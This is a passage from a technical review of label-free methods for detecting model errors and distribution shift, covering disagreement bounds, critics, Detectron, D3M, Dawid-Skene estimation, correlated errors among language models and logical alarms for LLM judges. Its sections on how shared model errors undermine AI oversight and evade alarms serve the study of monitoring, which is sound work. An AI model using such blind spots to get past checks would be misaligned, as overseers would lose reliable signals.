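The equality depends on the labels matching the votes. If every film in the group shows pneumonia, the error is 30%, and if none does, it is 70%. The runs' answers don't change with the labels, so the disagreement is 42% in all three cases.

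Jiang and colleagues also prove that the average gap between disagreement and error is at most the ensemble's calibration error, which they define as the sum of mismatches over all classes. For the networks that differed only in starting weights, the calibration error was 9.8 points and the actual gap was 3.0 points.

Under distribution shift, disagreement equaled error in some cases but not others. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photos, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. With pre-trained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except when networks trained on photos were tested on cartoons or sketches, or networks trained on sketches were tested on photos.

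### Checking the condition takes labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this argument is circular. Disagreement equals error if the ensemble is calibrated on the deployment data, but checking that calibration requires deployment labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when deployment data match the source data.

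Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement rate is just the error the ensemble would have if the labels followed its own predictions. With vote shares p₁, …, p_k for an input, this is

expected disagreement = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_k²)

The same formula works for the softmax probabilities of a single network. Disagreement between runs is therefore similar to average confidence, but it uses votes instead of probabilities. Both can give inaccurate estimates when a shift breaks calibration.

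Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration can be assumed by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10. They measured calibration on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet photos of the same ten classes. On both datasets, calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The bound is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when a hospital would most want to know the error.

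But the actual gap between error and disagreement levelled off in the same experiment, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The empirical pattern seems more robust than the proposed explanation for it.

### Agreement on the line

A linear relationship between disagreement and error can be useful even if the two aren't equal. Earlier work by Miller and colleagues found that plotting many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on source data often gives points close to a line. One could use this line to estimate a new model's deployment accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it requires deployment labels.

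In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted how often pairs of neural networks agreed on shifted data against how often they agreed on in-distribution data. Whenever the networks' accuracies on the two kinds of data lay on a line, their agreement rates did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a line fitted to the agreement rates can stand in for the accuracy line.

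The fit uses probit values, which convert a share into a position on the normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The method, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Compute the agreement of every pair of models on source data and on deployment data.
2. Fit: probit of deployment agreement = a × probit of source agreement + b.
3. Put a model's source accuracy into the same equation to estimate its deployment accuracy.

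For CIFAR-10 photos with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A source accuracy of 95% has a probit value of 1.645, so the line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, or an accuracy of 88.3% on the foggy photos. The line fitted to the models' true accuracies, which Baek and colleagues could measure because they had labels, gives 87.4%.

A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often each model agrees with the others in deployment. Each pair of models gives one equation:

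average probit accuracy of the pair in deployment = probit of deployment agreement + a × (average probit accuracy at source − probit of source agreement)

Three models give three equations for three unknown accuracies, and with more models the method finds the best overall fit. A hospital with only one network could use copies saved at different stages of its training. On two datasets, the accuracy estimates from such copies had average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points.

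The table shows how straight the lines were, as R², and the average error of three estimates in percentage points. "Plain agreement" takes the agreement rate itself as the accuracy, and ATC is the confidence-threshold method of Garg and colleagues:

| Deployment data | R², accuracy line | R², agreement line | Plain agreement | ATC | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
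| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| ImageNetV2 photos | 0.997 | 0.993 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 photos | 0.999 | 0.996 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 6.8 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 5.0 |

The linear relationship does not hold on the tumour slides or the wildlife photos. Models with the same source accuracy differ widely in accuracy on the tumour slides, so no line could predict one from the other. This failure is visible without labels, because the agreement points scatter too. Baek and colleagues present this as the method's main advantage over its rivals, which fail without warning. They also claim that ALine-D beats earlier methods even where the linear relationship does not hold, but average confidence did slightly better on the wildlife photos, with an error of 4.5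 points.

The check shows whether the agreement points lie on a line, but not whether the accuracy line has the same slope. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement points lie almost exactly on a line, but its slope is 0.839, compared with 0.768 for accuracy. The difference is statistically significant, and the accuracy estimates are off by about 4 percentage points. For other kinds of model, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, agreement often lies on a line whose slope and intercept don't match those for accuracy. Detecting such a mismatch requires labels, and Baek and colleagues offer no theory of why the lines match for neural networks.

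### Training a critic to disagree

Retrained networks show only the disagreements that happen to arise. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) instead search for the largest disagreement they can find. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on source data and disagree with it on deployment data. In effect, the critic's answers are the labels in the second world of the two-worlds argument.

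The critic is a new linear layer on top of the deployed network's features or logits. With two classes, training it to disagree means flipping the network's answers on deployment inputs and using them as labels. With more classes, Rosenfeld and Garg use a loss that pushes the logit of the network's answer below the average of the other logits.

They define the disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers as their disagreement rate in deployment minus their disagreement rate at the source. If the true labelling rule were itself a classifier, the model's disagreement with it would be the model's error, so

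deployment error = source error + discrepancy between the model and the true rule

The last term is unknown, and Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy between the model and the critic. Suppose the pneumonia network has a source error of 8%, and the critic disagrees with it on 22% of deployment films and 3% of source films, all held back from the critic's training. The bound on the deployment error is

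8% + (22% − 3%) = 27%

A further term allows for sampling error. With n_S source inputs, n_T deployment inputs and a permitted failure probability δ, it is

√( (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2·n_S·n_T) )

For 10,000 films of each kind and δ = 1%, this adds 3.4 points and raises the bound to 30.4%. With 2,000 of each, it adds 7.6 points. Some of the paper's test sets had as few as 68 inputs, for which the term is at least 18 points.

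The bound is only "almost" provable because it assumes that the true rule's discrepancy with the model is no larger than the critic's. In the example, the assumption is that the network's error rises by at most 19 points between the two hospitals. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. The theorem therefore still requires an assumption about deployment accuracy, but puts it in a form that people can judge. They argue that if every simple rule that fits the source labels implies a low deployment error, a low error is more likely than a very complicated true rule.

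Feature collapse can make the assumption fail. If patients with a new form of pneumonia have the same feature vectors as healthy patients, the critic can't disagree with the network on them without also disagreeing on healthy patients in the source data. The discrepancy is then small, even though the network misses every new case.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets. The table shows how often the true error was no higher than each method's figure. "Adversarial features" come from networks trained to make source and deployment inputs look alike, and the last column gives the average error in percentage points for the other networks:

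| Method | True error within the figure, other networks | True error within the figure, adversarial features | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% | 2% | 10.6 |
| DoC | 17% | 2% | 10.5 |
| ATC | 30% | 18% | 6.7 |
| Critic on features | 100% | 100% | 28.1 |
| Critic on logits | 99% | 75% | 15.0 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 76% | 42% | 8.3 |

An estimate that was too high as often as too low would score about 50% in the second column. The confidence methods score far below that because they usually overestimate accuracy. The critic's bounds rarely fail on ordinary networks, but they are loose. A bound typically 15 points above the true error would make a classifier with 5% error look like one with 20%.

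Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the failures on adversarial features. In the example, guessing that a film comes from deployment whenever the critic and the network disagree would be right on 22% of deployment films and 97% of source films, or 59.5% on average. Training features so that nothing can distinguish deployment films from source films therefore limits how much the critic can disagree with the network, whether or not the network is accurate.

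The bound is a conservative estimate with a high success rate on benchmarks, but it is not guaranteed to hold at the new hospital, because only labels from that hospital could confirm the assumption there.

### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses the same idea to warn of harmful shift. Its method, Detectron, trains a series of new classifiers to keep fitting the training data while disagreeing with the deployed model on a small batch of deployment inputs. In a batch of n inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than one additional correct answer on the training data. Each classifier concentrates on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with the deployed model.

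Some disagreement is possible even without a shift. Detectron therefore trains a second series of classifiers to disagree on held-back source inputs and compares the two disagreement rates. If the classifiers disagree on 14 of 20 deployment films but only 5 of 20 source films, the training data constrain the answers much less at the new hospital. Detectron then tests statistically whether the difference is too large to be due to chance.

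Ginsberg and colleagues prove that sufficiently higher disagreement on fresh deployment inputs implies covariate shift. The theorem doesn't imply that accuracy has fallen. It also assumes that the inputs used to measure disagreement were not used to train the classifiers. The practical test uses the same inputs for both, because splitting a batch of 20 would leave too few.

### D3M step by step

Detectron needs a new round of training for every batch and access to the training data, which is awkward for a hospital that can't store another hospital's patient records. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) to avoid both requirements.

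Engineers train a network whose last layer outputs a normal distribution for each logit instead of a single number. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability over these distributions.

The calibration step takes a batch of, say, 50 held-back source inputs without their labels. For each input, it draws logits from the distributions, converts them to probabilities using a softmax with an adjustable temperature, and samples a class from those probabilities. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which the sampled class differs from the deployed model's answer. The step repeats the random draws K times for the batch and keeps the highest rate. Repeating this for many batches shows how high the maximum usually is on source data.

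During deployment, the monitor computes the same maximum for a batch of inputs. At a 10% significance level, it raises an alarm if the result reaches the 90th percentile of the source values. For example, if that percentile is 30%, a result of 38% raises the alarm.

If nothing has changed, this rule gives a false-alarm rate of about 10% by construction. The stronger claims are that D3M detects harmful shifts and doesn't raise an alarm for harmless ones. These depend on assumptions about the shift and the true labelling rule, which roughly require that disagreement rises when, and only when, the deployed model gets worse.

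That is a demanding assumption, because D3M doesn't retrain anything. The chance that a randomly drawn class differs from the deployed answer is 1 minus the average probability of that answer. D3M's statistic is therefore close to mean uncertainty at an adjusted temperature, plus some noise from taking the highest of K draws. In the earlier example of adults and children, accuracy fell but the distribution of confidences stayed the same. If the logit distributions didn't change either, D3M would raise an alarm no more often than on source data.

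Nguyen and colleagues compared the monitors on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often each raised an alarm, in percent, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. The significance level was 10%, and D3M's false-alarm rate on source data stayed below that. The feature-distance monitor uses a variant of the Mahalanobis score:

| Deployment data | Feature distance | Detectron | D3M |
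|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records, other hospitals | 11 / 36 / 66 | 24 / 57 / 82 | 38 / 25 / 69 |
| CIFAR-10.1 photos | 5 / 3 / 4 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 40 / 45 / 74 |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17) | 16 / 40 / 89 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 89 / 93 / 99 |

Both disagreement methods detect the shift in the tumour slides from as few as 10 images. The feature-distance monitor almost entirely misses the change from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a new collection of photos that closely resembles the original. Detectron is usually somewhat more sensitive than D3M, and it is more consistent. On the heart-disease records, D3M's detection rate with batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, compared with 4 for Detectron, so a hospital using D3M might get a good or a poor monitor by chance.

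All three shifts in the table were harmful, so a monitor that responded to any change, harmful or not, would score just as well. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether monitors can tell the difference, using hospital records and a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They first trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on later half-year periods, in which its performance barely fell. D3M rarely raised an alarm, while other monitors did so more often. They then trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and ran it on data with increasing shares of other age groups. Performance fell clearly and all the monitors detected it, so D3M's advantage on these records was that it raised fewer false alarms.

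Detection may also depend on the type of model. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026) considers decision trees that keep learning from a stream of data. It hypothesizes that their disagreement is an unreliable sign of concept change because the trees don't adapt enough for a critic to show what they could learn.

### Marking likely errors

Unlike these methods, the self-training ensembles of Chen and colleagues identify which answers are wrong. They also estimate accuracy at the same time. The method trains several helper networks, flags the inputs on which most of them disagree with the deployed model, and gives each flagged input a provisional label, usually the helpers' majority answer. It then trains new helpers on the source data and the provisionally labeled inputs, and repeats. The estimated accuracy is the share of inputs that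 remain unflagged.

The repetition is meant to catch mistakes that a single helper would miss. A helper trained on the same data often makes the same mistakes as the deployed model, which leaves them unflagged and makes the accuracy estimate too high. Helpers can expose a mistake by getting the answer right or by giving varied wrong answers. Suppose the deployed model gets 100 of 1,000 films wrong. The first helpers might flag 60 of the wrong answers and 10 right ones, which gives an estimate of 93%. If the next round flags 85 wrong answers and 15 right ones, the estimate falls to the correct 90%.

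Chen and colleagues' guarantee requires the new helpers to keep disagreeing on flagged inputs, and to either be right or give varied predictions on the errors not yet flagged. On wildlife photos from iWildCam, one version of the method reduced the error of the accuracy estimate by at least 70% compared with earlier methods, and improved the F1 score for finding individual errors by at least 4.7%.

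### Versions that are wrong together

If every helper gives the same wrong answer, the method can't flag it. Every method that relies on retrained versions has this problem, because the versions learn from the same data and can pick up the same misleading pattern. Suppose all runs of the pneumonia network rely on a scanner mark that was correlated with pneumonia at the first hospital. At the second hospital, the mark is unrelated to pneumonia and misleads every run on the same 30% of films. If the runs disagree on only 4% of films, the disagreement suggests an error rate of about 4%, but the true rate is at least 30%.

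A critic is more likely to expose this reliance on the mark, because it can look for a rule that fits the source data without using the mark. It can succeed only if the network's features still contain enough information about the lungs. The source data must also include films on which the mark and the diagnosis disagree, or at least allow a rule that ignores the mark to fit almost as well as one that uses it.

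*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which covers monitoring risk decisions, describes the same limitation. A concept shift that affects all the models equally leaves their disagreement low, and a challenger trained on the same biased data doesn't help. Separately built models may share fewer mistakes, but how many fewer has to be measured.

Disagreement is therefore much more informative than agreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which tests language models on particular applications, treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness because models share training data. In one of its applications, a wrong translation passed the acceptance checks and was discovered only because a second model, tried for cost reasons, gave a different result. In open-ended tasks such as translation, disagreement doesn't prove an error, since two different outputs may both be acceptable.

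Shared mistakes don't matter when the question is only whether an update has made a model worse. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) starts from the fact that when the old and new versions agree on an input, that input adds nothing to the difference between their error rates, whatever its label. If a retrained pneumonia network gives the same answer as the old one on 99% of the second hospital's films, their accuracies there differ by at most 1 percentage point. This holds under any kind of shift, and the hospital can measure the agreement rate as precisely as it likes with unlabelled films. However, if the old version was wrong on 30% of the films, the new one is wrong on at least 29%.

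## Inferring accuracy from how independent models agree

Retrained versions of one network share so many mistakes that their agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy. But if several judges make mistakes independently, their answers alone can show how accurate each one is. A judge is any person or model that answers the same questions as the others, such as a radiologist, a classifier or a language model.

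Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the idea for patient records, which contain errors even though nobody knows the patient's true response. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, usually the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

1. Compute each judge's error rates as if the current guess were true.
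2. Recompute the probability of each possible answer to each question, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.

Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure", but Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) warn in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that it can settle on a local optimum rather than the best overall solution. Hanada and Futami still use the underlying model when they have three or more annotators.

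### Three judges and no answer key

With three judges and yes/no questions, no algorithm is necessary. Score each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, and let y be the correct answer. Suppose judge i has the same accuracy aᵢ on questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no". The judge's answer fᵢ multiplied by y is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when the judge is wrong, so its mean is

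eᵢ = aᵢ − (1 − aᵢ) = 2aᵢ − 1

This is the judge's edge over guessing, 0 for a coin flip and 1 for perfection. Computing it directly requires y. But y² is always 1, so f₁f₂ = (f₁y)(f₂y), and the left-hand side contains only the judges' answers. If their errors are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

mean of f₁f₂ = e₁e₂

Suppose the mean products are 0.48 for judges 1 and 2, 0.32 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.24 for judges 2 and 3. (They agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions.) Then

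e₁² = (e₁e₂)(e₁e₃) / (e₂e₃) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So e₁ is 0.8, e₂ is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and e₃ is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, which gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Two judges would not be enough to determine the accuracies, because a mean product of 0.48 could come from accuracies of 90% and 80% or from 98% and 75%.

The square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. These fit the data equally well, because switching which answer is correct on every question doesn't change the judges' answers. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) therefore assume explicitly in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* that more than half of the judges beat chance.

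The estimate is also less precise without labels. With 1,000 unlabelled questions, the estimate of 90% for judge 1 has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with just under 1 point if all 1,000 had labels. About 145 labelled questions would give the same precision for judge 1.

### Uneven classes

Judges are often better on one class than on the other. Parisi and colleagues handle this by subtracting each judge's mean answer before multiplying, which gives the covariance:

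covariance of fᵢ and fⱼ = (2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²)

Here πᵢ is judge i's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative cases, and b is the share of positives minus the share of negatives. The factor 1 − b² is the same for every pair, so ranking the judges does not require knowing b. Jaffe and colleagues also recover b from products of three judges' answers, and can then estimate each judge's accuracy on each class. This requires independence among triples of judges as well as pairs.

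The covariances are very small when a disease is rare. The factor 1 − b² is 0.90 when 34.2% of films show pneumonia, as at Mount Sinai, but only 0.047 at the NIH's rate of 1.2%. For two judges with accuracies of 90% and 80% on both classes, the covariance falls from 0.43 to 0.023. With 1,000 films, the sampling error is about 0.017, so the NIH could hardly distinguish these judges from guessers.

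None of this uses source data. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) extend the approach to other measures of loss and stress that the deployment data need not resemble the training data. They agree that some assumption is unavoidable, but the one they make is about independence.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints between questions. For example, if a classifier labels a chest X-ray both "normal" and "pneumonia", at least one answer is wrong. On four real datasets, the paper's accuracy estimates were within a few percent of the true values.

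### Shared mistakes look like correct answers

Suppose three identical models are each right on 60% of questions. They always agree, so every mean product is 1 and the formula gives each an accuracy of 100%.

Partial overlap in errors also distorts the estimate. Suppose three judges are each 80% accurate. All three get the same tenth of the questions wrong, which accounts for half of each judge's errors, and their other errors are independent. The mean products are all about 0.64, so the formula leaves out the shared errors and gives each judge an accuracy of 90%.

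*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) describes a method for grading independent judges that can sometimes detect, from the answers alone, that the judges are correlated. With three judges, for example, mean products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.10 would give judge 1 an edge of 1.24 and an accuracy of 112%, which is impossible, so some assumption must be false.

A fourth judge allows a better check because it gives six mean products for only four unknown edges. If the judges are independent, the product for judges 1 and 2 times the product for judges 3 and 4 must equal the product for 1 and 3 times the product for 2 and 4. If judge 4 is a copy of judge 3, the 70% judge, the first figure is 0.48 × 1 = 0.48 and the second is 0.32 × 0.24 = 0.077, so the check fails. Parisi and colleagues analyse a similar case, a "cartel" of judges who follow their own target instead of the truth.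 They show that a cartel leaves a recognisable pattern in the covariances, and that their way of combining the judges' votes still works when the cartel is small.

But the pattern disappears if all the models share the same errors. Suppose they all learned from one source that is right on 60% of questions, and each independently departs from it on 5% of questions. Their answers would agree exactly as often as those of independent models with 95% accuracy, so they would pass the four-judge check, even though each would be right on only 59% of questions. The method measures how closely the models follow whatever they have in common, whether or not it is correct.

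### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the overlap using the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer:

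| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% | 100% |

The random rate assumes that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option, which is rarely true. Two models with nothing in common might both choose the same misleading option. The reason they agree matters when the aim is to show that the models are alike, but not when estimating their accuracy from agreement, because a popular wrong answer violates the independence assumption either way.

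Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' regression, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by 2 points on Helm and 7 points on HuggingFace. Some pairs with no publicly known connection gave nearly identical wrong answers. For example, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more on errors, even after controlling for company and, on HuggingFace, for architecture and size.

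Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With four options and 80% accuracy, it is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65%. If the models actually agree on 80% of questions, the similarity is 0.42. (The full version uses the models' probabilities for each option, so two near-ties count as similar even if the top answers differ.)

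Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy across 130 models, even though they compared each model only with models from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, and using a different architecture didn't seem to be enough to avoid it.

More accurate models may still share fewer errors in total because they make fewer, but a method that assumes independence would miss a larger proportion of the errors that remain. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they don't cover the strongest current models, and both needed answer keys to measure the overlap.

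### Asking one model ten times

An easier way to get several judges is to ask one language model the same question repeatedly, since its answers vary at random. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested whether such answers can replace independent judges. Seven open-weight models judged whether each of 250 responses to reasoning questions was correct, ten times per response, under three prompts. People had already labelled the responses, so the researchers could check the results.

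If the correlation between repeated answers about the same response is ρ, then N answers carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten answers were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Asking a thousand times would not help much, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is at most 2 here.

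They first fitted a standard latent-class model, from the same family as Dawid and Skene's method. It treats the truth about each response as hidden and assumes that the ten answers are independent given that truth. Under that assumption, a judge with a 20% error rate would accept a correct response about eight times out of ten. Because real models mostly accepted a response every time or never, the fit estimated that the judge made almost no errors. It underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections, each as a share of its own class) in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark part, with a median shortfall of 31 points. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the true value.

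Zhang and Martinez then let each response have its own probability of acceptance, which adds one parameter for the correlation and generally requires five answers per response instead of three. With this change, the median error in the estimated total error rate was 13 points. On the balanced part, the 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the true rate about 90% of the time, but they averaged 53 points wide, which is too wide for most purposes.

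Without labels, this model's error depended on the judge's edge, 2π − 1. Its estimate of the share of correct responses was off by an average of 2.7 percentage points when the edge was above 0.8, and by 33.5 points when it was below 0.2. In seven of the 42 settings, the judge did no better than chance, which violates the assumption used to choose between 90% and 10%.

The researchers then revealed the labels of 10% of the responses. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of correct responses, and the AUC for ranking correct responses above incorrect ones:

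| Judge | Error, no labels | Error, 10% labelled | AUC, no labels | AUC, 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than chance (35 settings) | 12.2 points | 2.7 points | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| No better than chance (7 settings) | 27.3 points | 4.0 points | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The labels corrected the overall share but not the ranking. If a judge accepts correct and incorrect responses about equally often, its answers are little evidence of whether any one response is correct, and labels on other responses can't provide that evidence.

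Zhang and Martinez acknowledge that their figures overstate the benefit of labelling some of the responses. They chose the labelled responses so that the proportion of correct ones nearly matched the proportion in the whole set, which requires already having all the labels. If a user instead labelled 15 of 150 responses at random and half of the 150 were correct, the proportion correct among those 15 would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. Zhang and Martinez did see the same general pattern in simulations that chose the labelled responses at random.

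### What disagreement proves without independence

The lower limit on error for disagreeing versions of a model also applies to any two judges, however their errors are related. If they disagree on 30% of yes/no questions, they cannot both be more than 85% accurate, though one could be perfect and the other 70% accurate. If labels show that one judge is 95% accurate on these questions, the other must be between 65% and 75% accurate.

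The three judges from the derivation give a unanimous answer on 51% of the questions. At least one of them is wrong on each of the other 49%, so their average accuracy is at most 84%. It could be as low as 16%, because their unanimous answers could all be wrong. Assuming that the judges are independent and that most of them beat chance narrows this range to a single value, 80%.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, turn this kind of reasoning into an alarm. A user sets a requirement, for example that every judge must be right on more than half of the questions whose correct answer is "yes" and more than half of those whose correct answer is "no". The method checks every possible number of questions whose correct answer is "yes". If no number would allow all the judges to meet the requirement, at least one judge must be failing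 it.

The simplest version uses only the number of times each judge says "yes". Suppose P of 100 questions have the answer "yes". A judge who meets the requirement says "yes" more than P/2 times and fewer than P/2 + 50 times. Two such judges must have totals less than 50 apart, so totals of 80 and 25 would prove that at least one is failing. In Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues' illustration, the totals are 60 and 20. If 60 answers are truly "yes", the second judge fails because it can be right on at most 20 of them. But if only 30 are, both judges could pass, so the alarm would not go off. A stricter requirement makes the alarm more sensitive. If judges must reach 90% on each class, a difference of 10 is enough to trigger it.

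Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, applies the alarm to 25 comparisons between chatbot answers. GPT-4 and a panel of researchers graded each comparison as "first is better", "second is better" or "tie". The paper claims that the grades alone prove that at least one grader is less than 50% accurate on some category.

The published counts contradict this. Suppose the grader who gave the three grades 4, 18 and 3 times was right every time. The other grader then matches on 3 of the 4, 10 of the 18 and all 3 ties, which is more than half in every category. Both graders pass under this answer key, so the alarm should not go off. Both did fail in at least one category when measured against the majority vote of human experts, but their answers alone could not have proved it. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025)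 claims that any requirement above 46% would trigger the alarm on a test with 25 items. If it is the same test, that claim is also wrong, because the lowest score under this answer key is 10 out of 18, or 56%.

The principle holds even though the example is faulty. If the questions have correct answers and no possible answer key would let every judge pass, at least one judge must be failing, so an alarm cannot be false. The alarm does not show which judge is failing. Corrada-Emmanuel adds that a suspect answer key can be treated as another judge, but that the logic then cannot show whether the key or the judges are at fault.

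Agreement does not show that judges are accurate. Two judges who give the same answers to all 1,000 questions have the same accuracy, but it could be anything from 0 to 100%.

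## Consistency checks on outputs, and language models judging answers

Two judges who give different answers to the same question can't both be right, and similar reasoning applies to one model's answers to related questions. If a classifier finds pneumonia on a chest X-ray but not on a slightly brighter copy, one of the answers is wrong, because brightness doesn't change the diagnosis. We can establish this without knowing whether the patient has pneumonia.

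### Metamorphic tests

Software testers call this kind of check a metamorphic test. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) illustrates it with the rule sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.4 can still test a sine program by running it on 0.4 and π − 0.4. If the results clearly differ, the program has a bug. Equal results don't prove that it works, since a program that returns 0 for every input would also pass.

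Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It answered "neutral" for the original text and "entailment" for a paraphrase. The first answer was right, but the test could show only that one of the two was wrong.

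They collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of the relations, and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The models failed 18% of the tests on average. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), by the same group, reports failure rates of up to 80% for individual relations.

Cho and colleagues examined 937 of these failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real errors; the rest were false alarms. A violation proves an error only if the relation holds, and relations between texts often have exceptions. For example, one relation in the catalogue requires the output to stay the same after a tester removes sentences from a text, which is unreasonable if one of those sentences contained the answer. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. One of the more reliable relations involves swapping two names in a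 one-way relationship. If a model outputs that Ann is Ben's mother, it should output the opposite relation after the swap.

If the 937 failures were representative, about 11% of the tests exposed a real error. Most tests compare two answers, and when a valid relation fails, at least one of them must be wrong, so the models' average error rate on the tested texts was at least about 5%. Like disagreement between models, these tests put no upper limit on the error rate.

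How many faults such tests miss depends on the relations. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) applied 19 relations to an application already in use and found 8 problems that ordinary training and validation had not caught. The tests also caught 29 of 44 bugs that the researchers had inserted. Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, caught only 14.8% of the bugs they inserted. The inserted bugs were in program code, so neither figure is an estimate of how many of a trained network's wrong answers a test would find.

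### A car that vanishes for one frame

Metamorphic tests usually require someone to create altered inputs, but in some applications related inputs arrive anyway. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that was trained to find objects in still photos and then run on street video. It sometimes found a car in one frame, missed it in the next, and found it again in the one after. A car can't disappear for only a thirtieth of a second, so at least one of these outputs was wrong.

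A model assertion is a short program that checks a deployed model's outputs against a rule like this. Kang and colleagues wrote six, none longer than 60 lines. For each, they picked 50 alarms at random and checked by hand whether the model had made an error:

| Assertion | Real errors among 50 alarms |
|---|---|
| A car should not vanish briefly and reappear | 48 |
| A car should not appear for only a moment | 44 |
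| Three vehicles should not overlap heavily | 50 |
| A self-driving car's camera and laser scanner should detect the same vehicles | 49 |
| A heart-rhythm diagnosis should not switch away and back within 30 seconds | 50 |
| The same face in a news scene should keep its name, gender and hair colour | 50 |

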